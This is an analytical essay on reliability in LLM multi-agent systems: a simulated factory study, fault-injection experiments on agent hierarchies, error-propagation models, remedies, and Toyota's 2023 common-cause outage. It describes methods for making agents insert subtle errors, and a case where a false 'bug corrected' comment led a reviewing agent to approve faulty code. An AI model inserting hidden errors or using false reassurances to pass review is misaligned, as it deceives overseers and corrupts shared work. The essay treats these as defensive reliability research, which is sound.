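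A better argument for state injection is that it lets the agent check a machine's report against another record. If the conveyor reports that it has moved a plate to edge 1, but the injected state still has the plate at edge 0, the agent can suspect the conveyor. Without the injected state, a mismatch could equally mean that the agent had lost track of the plate.

This works only if the tracker gets the plate's position from a source other than the conveyor's report. The researchers' explanation of their results implies that it did. That is easy in a simulation, where the software stores every plate's position, but a real factory would need a separate sensor or camera at each edge. If the tracker relied on the conveyor's report, state injection would repeat any false report before every decision, and the agent would have even less reason to doubt it.

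### Removing impossible actions

A second program uses the same state to filter the agents' tools. Before each decision, it removes every action that is physically impossible at that moment. For instance, an agent can't inspect a plate that isn't in the inspection module, because the inspection tool isn't on its list.

The workstation at Gaithersburg in the 1980s checked a command after the controller had chosen it. *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration* (Lim and Kovalenko, 2025) describes a similar check on a language model's choices. The model acts as the central agent and picks a machine to replace one that has failed. A conventional program then checks that the machine exists and that the new settings are within its operating and safety limits. If the choice fails a check, the program returns the reason and the model tries again,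 up to a fixed number of times.

A factory can use both methods. Filtering beforehand avoids those failed attempts, while checking afterwards works better for numerical settings, because nobody can list every permitted spindle speed as a separate tool.

Neither method blocks a permitted action that makes no sense, and neither do OpenShell's access rules. The filter will let an agent insert a defective block, remove it and insert another from the same magazine indefinitely. It can also hide the right action if the recorded state is wrong. If a sensor fails to detect a plate inside the recycling module, the filter removes the tool for unloading it, and the agent can't clear the module even if it has worked out what happened.

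### Nine challenges, ten runs each

The agents faced nine production challenges. They had ten attempts at each under every design, or 90 runs per design.

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five identical blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Five different blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Blocks from two modules, one rotated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4. As 3, with an empty magazine to refill | 100% | 100% | 100% |
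| 5. As 3, with a defective block on the first attempt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7. All blocks in one assembly module defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8. Assembly module falsely reports success | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9. Conveyor falsely reports success | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| **All runs** | **87%** | **93%** | **93%** |

Across the three designs, all 150 runs of the first five challenges succeeded. That is a good result for a fairly small model, but the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

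The single agent was the fastest, averaging 163 seconds over the nine challenges, compared with 279 for the orchestrator and 353 for the peers. The peers spent time sending messages and competed for the same graphics card, so separate hardware might narrow the gap.

### Caught in a loop over defective blocks

In Challenge 7, every block in the assembly module at edge 1 is defective. The assembly module at edge 2 has good blocks of the same types. No machine reports a fault, so the agents have to notice the pattern in the inspection results.

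In its failed runs, the orchestrator repeated the same round:

1. It sends the plate to edge 1 and asks the assembly agent for five blocks.
2. The assembly agent inserts them and truthfully reports that it has finished.
3. The inspection agent finds the product faulty.
4. The orchestrator has the blocks removed and sends the plate back to edge 1.

Every message in this loop is true and every action is allowed, but the orchestrator never infers that the next five blocks from edge 1 will probably be bad too.

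Even its two successful runs took 258 and 292 calls, though an agent that knew about the defect would have needed only 18. In Challenge 5, one rejected plate adds 21 calls to the minimum. At that rate, the orchestrator went through roughly a dozen rejections before it switched modules. The researchers put the average time at 1,050 seconds, or 17.5 minutes, and the average computing cost at about 26 cents at cloud prices. In a real factory, lost production would cost far more than the computing.

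The single agent switched modules in all ten runs, with between 23 and 77 calls. In one run, it reasoned that it should try the other module "just in case edge 1 is producing defective blocks". The researchers call this emergent fault diagnosis. "Just in case" sounds more like a sensible guess, though switching was what the job needed.

Challenge 5 helps explain why an agent might fall into the loop. In that challenge, the first attempt contains a defective block and the second succeeds, so sending the plate back is correct. An agent can't tell the two situations apart after one rejection, but it should be able to after three.

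It isn't clear why the orchestrator was so much worse at this. Its instructions specified which module handles which type of block and where to send a plate after inspection, and it may have followed them too strictly. But the single agent also had a step-by-step workflow, and the researchers didn't test whether different wording would have broken the loop.

A conventional program could have broken it by switching to the other module after two rejected plates from the same one. Köhle and colleagues argue that engineers can't list silent faults in advance. That is true of the faults' causes, but a program can check the outcome without knowing the cause. The study didn't include a conventional program for comparison, so it can't show that language models handle these faults better than a few general rules would.

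### An assembly module that inserts nothing

Challenge 8 is a silent fault in the strict sense. The assembly module at edge 1 reports five successful insertions but places no blocks, and the plate then fails inspection.

The agents now have conflicting information from two machines. Either the assembly module is wrong about the blocks, or the inspection module is wrong about the plate. In this challenge the inspection module is always right, so switching to the other assembly module solves the problem. The peers and the single agent did this in every run, in fewer than 60 calls. The orchestrator did so in seven runs, one of which took 230 calls.

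No challenge included a faulty inspection module. Such a module, like the inaccurate camera in the Midea example, could have misled the agents until someone checked the product another way. The agents' success in Challenge 8 therefore depended on one reliable source of information, the inspection module.

### Sending the plate the other way round

In Challenge 9, the conveyor can't move a plate clockwise from edge 0 to edge 1, but reports that it has. The remedy is to send the plate counter-clockwise, past edges 5, 4, 3 and 2, to edge 1.

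The orchestrator found this route in all ten runs. It ordered the clockwise move, received a report of success, and saw in the injected state that the plate was still at edge 0. After further attempts, it switched to the counterclockwise route. The runs took 26 to 71 calls, compared with a minimum of 21, so some involved a good deal of trial and error.

The peers solved only half their runs. The agent at edge 0 controls only its own stretch of conveyor, so it can't send the plate the long way round by itself. The other agents on that route have to learn about the blockage and pass the plate in an unusual direction. The researchers say the diagnosis became diluted as it passed from one agent to the next.

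The single agent solved four runs. It could see the whole factory and control the whole conveyor, but it often got stuck repeating the failed move. The researchers suggest it had too much to consider at once because it also had to track assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery. Its text grew with every attempt, and its runs used about six times as many tokens (the small units of text a model processes) as the orchestrator's.

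### Does the orchestrator's success come from hierarchy?

Köhle and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's result in Challenge 9 to its global view of the conveyor network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the single agent also had a global view and failed six times in ten.

The orchestrator's narrower job is a more likely explanation. It ran the conveyor and left the details of assembly and inspection to other agents, so a conveyor fault was within its specialty. The researchers mention this narrower task when they discuss the single agent's failures. If so, the orchestrator did well because it specialized in the conveyor, and its authority over the other agents may have mattered little.

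A further experiment could separate the effect of hierarchy from that of the division of labour. Researchers could give the conveyor to a seventh module agent and leave the orchestrator only the power to assign work. They could also add a conveyor agent to the peer-to-peer design, with no authority over the other agents. If the peers then solved Challenge 9, the division of labour would explain the original difference. If the orchestrator still did better without controlling the conveyor, that would be evidence for hierarchy. Fault tests on tasks outside factories can offer a second check.

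The layout also favours central control. All plates travel on one ring, which the researchers acknowledge puts the peers at a disadvantage. In a factory where robots carry parts directly between machines, a blocked path might hinder the peers less.

### What 78 against 84 can show

The overall solve rates of 87% and 93% (78 and 84 of 90 runs) are too close to show which design is more reliable. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in five, according to Fisher's exact test.

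The averages also depend on which challenges the researchers included. Without Challenge 7, the orchestrator would have come first with 95%, ahead of the peers with 94% and the single agent with 93%. Without Challenge 9, the orchestrator would have come last with 85%, and the single agent would have scored 100%. A factory with reliable conveyors and variable materials has reason to read the results differently from one with unreliable conveyors and consistent materials.

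Some differences on individual challenges are much harder to explain by chance. On the same test, two equal designs would produce a split as uneven as the one in Challenge 7, two solved runs against ten, about once in 1,400 comparisons. They would produce a split as uneven as the one in Challenge 9, ten against four, about once in 90. The orchestrator's seven against ten in Challenge 8 could well be chance.

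So the designs probably have different weaknesses, at least with this model and these instructions. A stronger model might escape the loop in Challenge 7 under any of the designs. Ten runs is also a small sample, since a design that fails one run in five would still succeed in all ten about one time in nine.

The simulation leaves out noisy sensor readings, network delays and plates that stick halfway between two positions, all of which make faults harder to recognise in a real factory. The researchers name the first two among the study's limitations and say that larger factories remain an open question.

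They also call the orchestrator a single point of failure, but they did not test what happens when it stops in any run. The single agent is as central as the orchestrator, and all three designs use the same message broker, state tracker and filter. If the broker fails, all six independent peers stop communicating.

The agents work alone except in Challenge 4, where an operator confirms that an empty magazine has been refilled. A person watching the live display of the factory might well have noticed the third or fourth rejected plate in Challenge 7. A simple rule could have alerted that person, for example whenever a plate failed inspection twice.

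### Write the program first, then run it

Köhle and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps language models away from the running machines. The agents receive a production order and work out a sequence of calls in the simulator, which checks whether the product comes out right. An engineer reviews and approves the finished program before it runs on the real equipment.

This makes approval much more practical. An engineer who had to approve every call in Challenge 3 would make at least 20 decisions for each plate. With a finished program, the engineer reads the calls once, and the factory can repeat them for a thousand plates. The advantage shrinks if every order is different, which is the kind of production these agents are supposed to help with. The finished program also runs without the model, like the PLC code that Rockwell's agents draft.

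Other researchers use the simulation to check an agent's decisions before they reach the running plant. In *From Detection to Action*, a simulation agent tests the proposed response to a fault, including the timing of each step and the interlocks that apply. A validation agent then approves the response or sends it back with the reason, such as a breached limit or a recovery that takes too long. Similarly, in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), a corrective action reaches the plant only if the simulation shows it is safe.

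As in the gas plant example with dirty heat exchangers, the simulator has to match the real equipment. In Challenge 9, the clockwise route would pass in a simulator with a working conveyor. *From Detection to Action* addresses this by giving the simulator the current fault, but a person or another system has to identify that fault first.

The two approaches could work together. The factory would run an approved program and compare each reported result with an independent sensor reading. If a plate didn't arrive, the program would stop and alert a person, and an agent could suggest the likely cause. The agent would mark the affected stretch of conveyor as blocked in the simulator, write a new program and submit it for approval. The line would stand still meanwhile, perhaps for several minutes, but the orchestrator in Challenge 7 lost more time than that while running.

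## Experiments that inject faults into hierarchies of AI agents

Published experiments give conflicting results on whether a hierarchy of AI agents contains errors or spreads them. In one study, hierarchical teams lost less accuracy than other teams when researchers corrupted an agent. In another, from October 2026, teams with a supervisor succeeded in 3.2% of runs with a communication fault, compared with 53.0% for a different design.

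Most of the tasks involved mathematics, coding or text, such as translating sentences or answering questions from web pages. None of the experiments involved controlling a factory, so their percentages don't predict how a production line would perform. But the experiments do show how errors move between agents, and most include far more runs than the simulated factory's ten per challenge.

The results differ largely because the researchers injected different faults. A worker agent can make mistakes, a supervisor can give bad instructions, or a message between them can get lost, and a hierarchy that copes with one of these faults may fail under another. The researchers also used the word "hierarchy" for quite different teams of agents.

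### A faulty worker under a judge

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) compared six existing systems that use three kinds of structure. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next and gets no reply. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent ranks above others that also talk among themselves. One of the hierarchical systems, for example, has two debaters and a judge that gives the final answer.

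In the main tests, the researchers made one agent faulty at a time, always one that did the work itself, such as a coder or a debater. They used two methods:

- **AutoTransform** rewrites the agent's role description. The agent keeps doing its job but slips in mistakes that are hard to notice.
- **AutoInject** leaves the agent alone and intercepts its messages. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones.

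The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 trick questions in arithmetic, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. The table gives average scores out of 100 with GPT-4o. The last column shows the average loss across both methods and two models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

| Structure | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject | Average loss, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
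| Linear | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 points |
| Flat | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 points |

The paper's conclusion gives hierarchy's losses as 12.1% and 9.2%. These are the GPT-3.5 losses as a share of the starting score, so they don't contradict the table. Hierarchy also came first with Meta's Llama 3.1 model, but it lost 9.2 points under AutoTransform and 20.5 under AutoInject, so the 5.5-point loss doesn't hold for every model.

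Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent always receiving several versions of the answer from agents that worked on the same subtask. If one debater is wrong, for example, the judge can compare its answer with the other's. Most factory hierarchies don't allow this comparison, because the manager gives each job to one machine and gets one report back. The result therefore supports having two workers do the same job at least as much as it supports having a supervisor.

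A later experiment fits that explanation. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several workers, on questions that need facts from two Wikipedia pages. The injected fault made one worker always return an unrelated search result. When every worker could search all of Wikipedia, the system still gave exactly the right answer to 45% of the questions, about the same as without the fault. When each worker could search only half, the fault cut accuracy from 25.5% to 6.5%. Both setups had an orchestrator, but the other workers could supply whatever the faulty one had missed only when they could search all of Wikipedia.

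The six systems in Huang and colleagues' main comparison differ not only in structure but also in their number of agents and their instructions. The researchers therefore also built two teams of four agents for the arithmetic questions. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and accuracy fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on the method of injecting faults. In the other, all four agents communicated with each other, and accuracy fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. There were only 50 questions, so the team with a leader lost three or four correct answers and the team without one lost four or six. The researchers treat this slim advantage as confirmation of their main comparison.

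More noticeable errors also sometimes did less harm. When AutoInject corrupted one message in five, three of the six systems did slightly better with 60% of the lines in those messages wrong than with 40%, because other agents noticed the damage and asked for a correction. A false reassurance could lead an agent to accept an error. In one example, a reviewing agent found a bug in some code but approved the same code after a comment was added stating that the bug had been corrected. A false "sensor replaced" entry in a maintenance log might mislead a manager agent in the same way, even if the readings show that the sensor is still faulty.

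### A faulty planner

In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues corrupted two agents at once in AgentVerse, one of the hierarchical systems, using the 50 arithmetic questions. In AgentVerse, a planner sets the approach, a solver works out the answer and a critic reviews it.

| Faulty agents | AutoInject | AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20% | 16% |
| Solver and critic | 14% | 14% |
| Solver and planner | 12% | 2% |

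Without any fault, the team answered 28% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that faults in the planner do the most harm, because one wrong step in the plan misdirects all the reasoning that follows. But under AutoInject, the team answered seven questions correctly with a faulty critic and six with a faulty planner. Under AutoTransform, it answered seven with a faulty critic and one with a faulty planner. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap as large as the one under AutoTransform would still appear by chance in about one of every 17 comparisons.

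Another test compared a fault in the agent that assigns tasks with a fault in the agent that carries them out. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, solved 22.0% of the programming problems when its product manager was faulty and 26.8% when its engineer was. Camel, a two-agent system, solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when its assistant was. These gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164. Both results are in the same direction as the first test's, but Huang and colleagues class MetaGPT as linear and Camel as flat, so neither system is a hierarchy by their definition.

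These results have a plausible mechanism. Camel's assistant had trouble recognising bad instructions because its role was to follow them. Repetition can also make errors more likely to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes a model in which an agent becomes more likely to adopt an error as more of its neighbours mention it. If a supervisor sends the same false claim to five workers and each repeats it in a report, the supervisor receives five apparent confirmations of its mistake.

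On a shop floor, a manager agent might misread a customer's order for right-handed brackets and tell four cells to make left-handed ones. All four make them well and truthfully report success. Assigning two workers to the same job wouldn't catch the mistake, since both would follow the same wrong instruction. Somebody has to compare the instruction with the customer's order.

### A lost or damaged message

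In the October 2026 study, every agent worked normally and only the communication failed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. They used three language models and three designs:

- **Sequential:** A planner instructs a worker. The worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
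- **Hierarchical:** A supervisor instructs one worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.
- **Flat:** This is the sequential chain with an extra direct path that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

With faults, the flat design succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential design in 3.3% and the hierarchical design in 3.2%. Huang and colleagues use these labels differently. Here, the hierarchy has only one worker, so its supervisor has no second answer to compare with the first, and the flat team is a chain with a bypass.

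The placement of the faults explains most of the gap. The main experiment used six kinds of fault. One removed the request to the worker. The other five affected the worker's evidence on its way up the hierarchy, so that it arrived late, outdated, incomplete or altered, or didn't arrive at all. The direct path carried a copy of the evidence taken before the fault, so the deciding agent still received sound evidence.

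When the evidence message went missing, the flat design's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than either other design's. When the fault came earlier, in the request or in the data the worker received from its tools, the difference was below 0.7 points, because both paths depended on the same missing or damaged information. The experiment therefore shows the value of a second path for evidence, but little about supervisors themselves. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a supervisor with a direct path to the evidence, which might have done as well as the flat design.

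The scoring was also strict, because some tasks required complete evidence for the final answer. One run on a discussion forum produced the right answer but counted as a failure because three required fields of evidence were missing. This rule makes sense for a plant that must prove it inspected a part, but it lowers the success rates.

Some lost messages did little harm because the worker soon received another. In the website administration tasks, the worker kept reading pages. Of 110 runs that lost an observation in the sequential and hierarchical designs with one of the models, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 that received no later table all failed. In a factory, a controller that reads a temperature every second can miss one reading with little harm, but a supervisor that misses the only message about a failed batch may ship that batch.

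Damaged messages were harder to detect than missing ones. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when messages arrived incomplete and zero when the evidence message was late or missing. The direct path mostly removed failures that would have been noticed anyway and barely reduced the silent ones, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs.

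### Ordinary errors and deep hierarchies

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT studied naturally occurring agent errors in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Independent agents, whose results the system merely combined, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. The factor was 4.4 in centralised teams, where an orchestrator checked results before combining them.

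These factors refer to errors in the record of a run. They can't apply to the rate of wrong final answers, because a 10% failure rate would become 172%. The comparison is also with agents that don't check one another at all, which is a weak baseline.

Smaller amplification didn't always mean better results. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A production sequence is more like the planning task.

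A hierarchy can also lose correct information on the way up. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many of the findings at the bottom reach the top:

Y = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N¹⁻ᵟ

Here N is the number of findings, k is the number of tiers and Y is the expected number that survive. C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary, μ is the chance that a subordinate understands its instructions, and δ describes how quickly findings get lost as more of them compete for attention. From public records of agents at work, He estimates C at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34.

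The last factor in the formula doesn't depend on the number of tiers, so splitting the work into smaller portions doesn't recover the findings lost from a crowded summary. Each added tier multiplies the yield by C × μ, or 0.536. Two tiers deliver 53.6% of what a single agent would, three deliver 28.7% and four deliver 15.4%. Out of 400 findings, a single agent would deliver about 30 and two tiers about 16.

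The losses would probably be smaller in a factory. He measured C by checking whether an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, but an agent may have had good reason to ignore a result. A supervisor that receives 40 reports of normal operation should ignore most of them too. Alarms with a fixed format can also pass through several layers without being summarised.

In the same model, depth helps protect the top agent from errors. With 400 findings and two tiers, the top agent reads 20 summaries, so it has 20 chances to absorb an error instead of 400. An error it absorbs can persist because its memory lasts for the whole job, while a subordinate's mistakes can disappear when its task ends. He weighs this protection against the lost findings and arrives at an optimum of two or three tiers. Hierarchy will therefore look better in a study that counts errors at the top than in one that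 counts missing information.

### When a hierarchy contains a fault

Sorted by type of fault, the results conflict much less:

| Fault | The hierarchy can contain it if | It spreads if |
|---|---|---|
| Bad worker | The supervisor has a second answer or an independent measurement | The worker's own report is the only information |
| Bad supervisor | A subordinate or an outside check can reject the order | The workers carry out every order |
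| Lost or damaged message | The information has another route, or the receiver can request it again | There is one route and the message still looks complete |

A supervisor can have the right information and still fail to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs back to the original mistake, which typically occurred five steps before the first visible symptom. In 90% of the failed Magentic-One runs, the agents had evidence against the mistake but didn't use it. The orchestrator's record of progress helped the system detect trouble in 41% of the runs, mostly by flagging loops, but the system didn't then respond effectively. Similarly, the orchestrator in the simulated factory kept ordering blocks from the defective module.

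Checks can also fail in ways that depend on how the agents are organised. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) finds that pipelines tend to lose information between stages, while in centralised teams the central agent's checking criteria gradually stop matching what its workers do. A supervisor might keep checking hole diameters after the workers have switched to a part whose critical dimension is its thickness.

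### Twenty hand-offs in a row

Errors add up over hand-offs between agents as they do over a long series of commands. Suppose a job passes through 20 hand-offs, each correct 98% of the time, and one error spoils the job. The chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one job in three fails.

Now add a check that corrects 80% of the errors. The error rate per hand-off drops from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of success rises to 0.996²⁰, or 92%. In general, if p is the error rate, d is the share of errors the check corrects and n is the number of hand-offs, the chance of success is

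(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so an error at one hand-off doesn't change the chance of an error at another. It also assumes that the check has the same 80% chance of catching each error and never spoils correct work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions about independence and detection in its model of a central agent that checks its workers.

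Changing the assumptions about the check has a large effect:

| Check | Correct per hand-off | All 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 67% |
| Corrects 80% of errors | 99.6% | 92% |
| Corrects 80%, but spoils 1% of correct hand-offs | 98.6% | 76% |
| Corrects only 20%, because it shares the worker's blind spots | 98.4% | 72% |
| Two independent checks, each correcting 80% | 99.92% | 98% |

Checks that share blind spots can miss the same error. This is a common-cause failure, like Toyota's 2023 stoppage, and can happen when the checks use the same language model, drawing or sensor. A second check with the same weaknesses as the first would leave the success rate at 92%.

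Errors can also cluster without lowering the success rate. Suppose one job in ten starts with a wrong drawing, which gives every hand-off in that job a 20% chance of error, and all other jobs run perfectly. The average hand-off is still 98% correct, but now about 90% of jobs succeed instead of 67%. But a checker using the same wrong drawing would approve the bad jobs. Dependence between a worker and its checker is therefore usually worse than dependence between one hand-off and the next.

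*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments in which the same misleading information is either given to every agent that receives the shared input or planted at a single agent. The researchers measure how strongly a change in each agent's input alters its output, then combine these measurements along the route the messages take. This lets them track errors that partly survive, rather than assuming that an error either survives whole or disappears. In a simplified version, three agents in a row that each pass on 60% of an error would leave about 22% of it.

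They tested this on questions about knowledge and reasoning with six team structures, including a hierarchical one. The predicted ranking of the set-ups by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that ignored the intermediate steps. An engineer could use the same approach to test agents one at a time before connecting them, although nobody has shown that it works with machines.

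### Remedies that researchers have tested

Direct evidence paths have the clearest support. In a follow-up test by Zhou and colleagues, the flat design succeeded in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the main path, and in none when it affected every path. A factory could apply this by sending an inspection camera's result both to the manager agent and directly to the program that releases the product. If both messages travel over the same wireless network, a network failure would still stop both.

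Independent checks work best when they go back to the source. Zhou and colleagues had a program check whether the evidence was complete and belonged to the right item. If the check failed, the system fetched the evidence again from the source. This raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete evidence and from 50.0% to 100% for evidence about the wrong item. Asking for another copy of a damaged message would have returned the same damage. The new evidence also has to arrive by a working route. When the fault affected the repeat deliveries too, the sequential design failed all 18 runs.

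Huang and colleagues instructed every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector, also a language model, that reviewed and corrected all messages. In a linear coding team, AutoTransform had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. When there was no fault, the challenges alone lowered the score slightly, from 76.2 to 74.6, possibly because agents "corrected" good code. The inspector used the same kind of model as the workers, so its success with planted errors may not extend to mistakes the model makes on its own.

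New evidence helps most when it goes to the weakest agent in a team. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to find the agent whose work had deteriorated more than its inputs could explain, and gave that agent documents retrieved for the original question. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and the system processed 16% more text.

Acknowledged hand-offs deal with agents and messages that disappear. In the chain version of PANDA, an agent that passes on a task stays responsible for it until the next agent has done its part, forwarded the result and sent back the message DONE. If the next agent fails before then, the first agent gives the task to a replacement. Each new attempt has a higher number, so the system can stop an old attempt that is still running.

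Zhou and colleagues tested a related method that resends missing messages and discards duplicates. It raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for both kinds of fault. Of 106 failures in their study of remedies, this method fixed 67.9% and the evidence checks fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap, so a system needs both. Discarding duplicates matters especially with machines, because a robot that receives "insert a block" twice may insert two. Acknowledgements don't reveal silent faults, though, because the faulty component would also send DONE.

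Less evidence supports replaceable leaders. In PANDA's main crash test, at least one agent stopped during every task. All three versions of PANDA produced an answer every time, while Magentic-One and two other systems never did. PANDA's answers were reasonably accurate. However, PANDA's designers ran the test, and the other systems had no comparable way to recover.

For teams with an orchestrator, Laws and Nita-Rotaru suggest that the agent that first received the task should watch the orchestrator, and that another agent should keep a copy of its plan and progress. If the orchestrator crashes, the copy allows a quick restart. The test shows that a team can replace its members, but Laws and Nita-Rotaru don't report separate results for orchestrator crashes, so it doesn't show how reliably a team can replace its orchestrator.

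A leader that has only lost contact may reconnect after being replaced and continue sending commands, leaving the machines with two supervisors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a remedy from distributed computing. Each period of authority gets a number, and the system that receives a command rejects it if its number is out of date. In a factory, this check would belong in the PLC or in a gateway in front of it, because the old leader may have no record of its replacement.

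The new leader also has to locate the parts before it resumes, since the machines may have kept moving after the plan was last copied. If the old leader's plan was wrong, the copy contains the same mistake.

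## Toyota's 2023 stoppage: one ordering system halts fourteen plants

On 29 August 2023, all 14 of Toyota's assembly plants in Japan stopped because the company's computers could no longer process orders for parts. The ordering system was conventional software, not AI, and its backup failed in the same way. A factory that hands its planning to a supervisory AI can become just as dependent on one system.

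### A disk without enough space

The trouble began with regular maintenance on Sunday 27 August. According to Toyota, the work involved deleting and reorganising data accumulated in a database. The disk ran out of space and the system stopped, making several servers that processed parts orders unavailable. Toyota doesn't explain why the clean-up needed extra space, though databases often write a new copy of the data before erasing the old one. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota couldn't switch to it.

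The malfunction appeared during the day on Monday. Twelve plants were idle during Tuesday's day shift, TTNews reported in *Toyota to Resume Japan Plants After Rare System Malfunction*, and by the evening shift the stoppage covered 28 lines in all 14 plants. Toyota moved the data to a server with more capacity that day, and the plants resumed work on Wednesday. The company ruled out a cyberattack and said it had reproduced the failure while preparing countermeasures.

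A full day's production at the 14 plants was worth about $356 million in revenue, according to a Reuters estimate carried by Insurance Journal (2023). The estimate multiplies Toyota's average output in Japan, about 13,500 vehicles a day, by its average sale price worldwide. It doesn't measure the loss, because a carmaker can build some of the missing cars later. But an analyst quoted in RTÉ's *Toyota to restart Japan production tomorrow after system failure* says the plants were already running at full capacity and had little room to catch up.

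### Why working machines stood idle

The plants stopped because they couldn't order components and kept too few in stock to keep running without new orders. Toyota's statements give no sign of a fault on the assembly lines. Under just-in-time production, as Toyota describes it, each process keeps the minimum number of parts it needs and collects replacements from the process before it. A car contains more than 30,000 parts, and one missing part can keep it from being finished.

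The servers failed on Monday, but the lines didn't stop until Tuesday, which suggests that the plants had enough orders and parts to finish Monday's work.

Just-in-time production originally worked without a central computer, and lecture notes from MIT state that central planning can't achieve it. People at each process take only what they need from the previous one, and a card called a kanban signals the previous process to make replacements. Toyota moved from printed cards to an internet-based version more than 20 years before the stoppage. If the failed servers were part of that version, as the Reuters report implies, thousands of local signals had come to depend on the same few machines.

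A single point of failure can also lie outside the company. On 1 March 2022, Toyota stopped 28 lines at 14 plants, the same numbers as in 2023, after a system failure at one supplier, Kojima Industries. Kojima had found a virus on a file server. Toyota restarted the next day using a backup network, which was evidently separate enough from the failed system to keep working.

### When the backup shares the fault

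One cause disabled both Toyota's main server and its backup, which made this a common-cause failure. A diagram showing a main server with a backup would not make this weakness obvious. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, split such a cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic problem, which at Toyota was the lack of disk space during maintenance. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that problem, which at Toyota was the shared system. Other coupling factors include shared software, location, procedures and maintenance staff.

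The assembly lines stopped because the servers had failed. This is a different kind of failure, called a cascade. Larger stocks of parts would have delayed the cascade but would not have improved the backup.

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Suppose each of two units fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from causes that disable both. The chance that both fail is then about

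βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. If the two units were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.0001, so when one failure in ten has a shared cause, losing both units is about eleven times as likely.

The same formula shows which improvements are worth paying for:

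| Arrangement | Chance that every unit fails |
|---|---|
| Two units, p = 0.01, β = 0.1 | 0.00108 |
| Add a third identical unit | 0.00100 |
| Two units, half as many failures each (p = 0.005) | 0.00052 |
| Two units, half the share of common causes (β = 0.05) | 0.00059 |

Adding a third copy hardly helps, because in this model a common cause disables every copy. Halving β helps almost as much as making both units twice as reliable.

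β is hard to estimate. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of 0.5 to 5% for logic computers and 1 to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that some of the checklist's questions are ambiguous and its scores seem arbitrary. β is also an average, so it can hide a particular weakness. For example, two servers may usually fail separately but fail together every time their shared disk fills up.

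### Two supervisory AIs with something in common

Suppose a factory installs a second supervisory AI to take over from the first or to check its decisions. Anything the two share is a possible coupling factor:

| Shared part | How both could fail |
|---|---|
| Model | Both misread the same unusual order, or one update makes both worse |
| Prompt | An outdated rule in the instructions misleads both |
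| Data feed | A stuck sensor gives both the same false reading |
| Cloud provider | An outage cuts off both |

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure problems are the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Renting two different models from the same cloud provider may therefore not protect a factory from the most likely cause of an outage.

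Shared mistakes are harder to notice because two AIs that agree look reliable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often different models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models and multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a set of test results from Stanford covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the same measure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

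In a factory, two AIs might each assign the same 1,000 jobs to machines and get the same 20 wrong. If they made the same wrong choice on 12 of those 20 jobs (60%), comparing their answers would flag eight bad assignments and miss the other 12.

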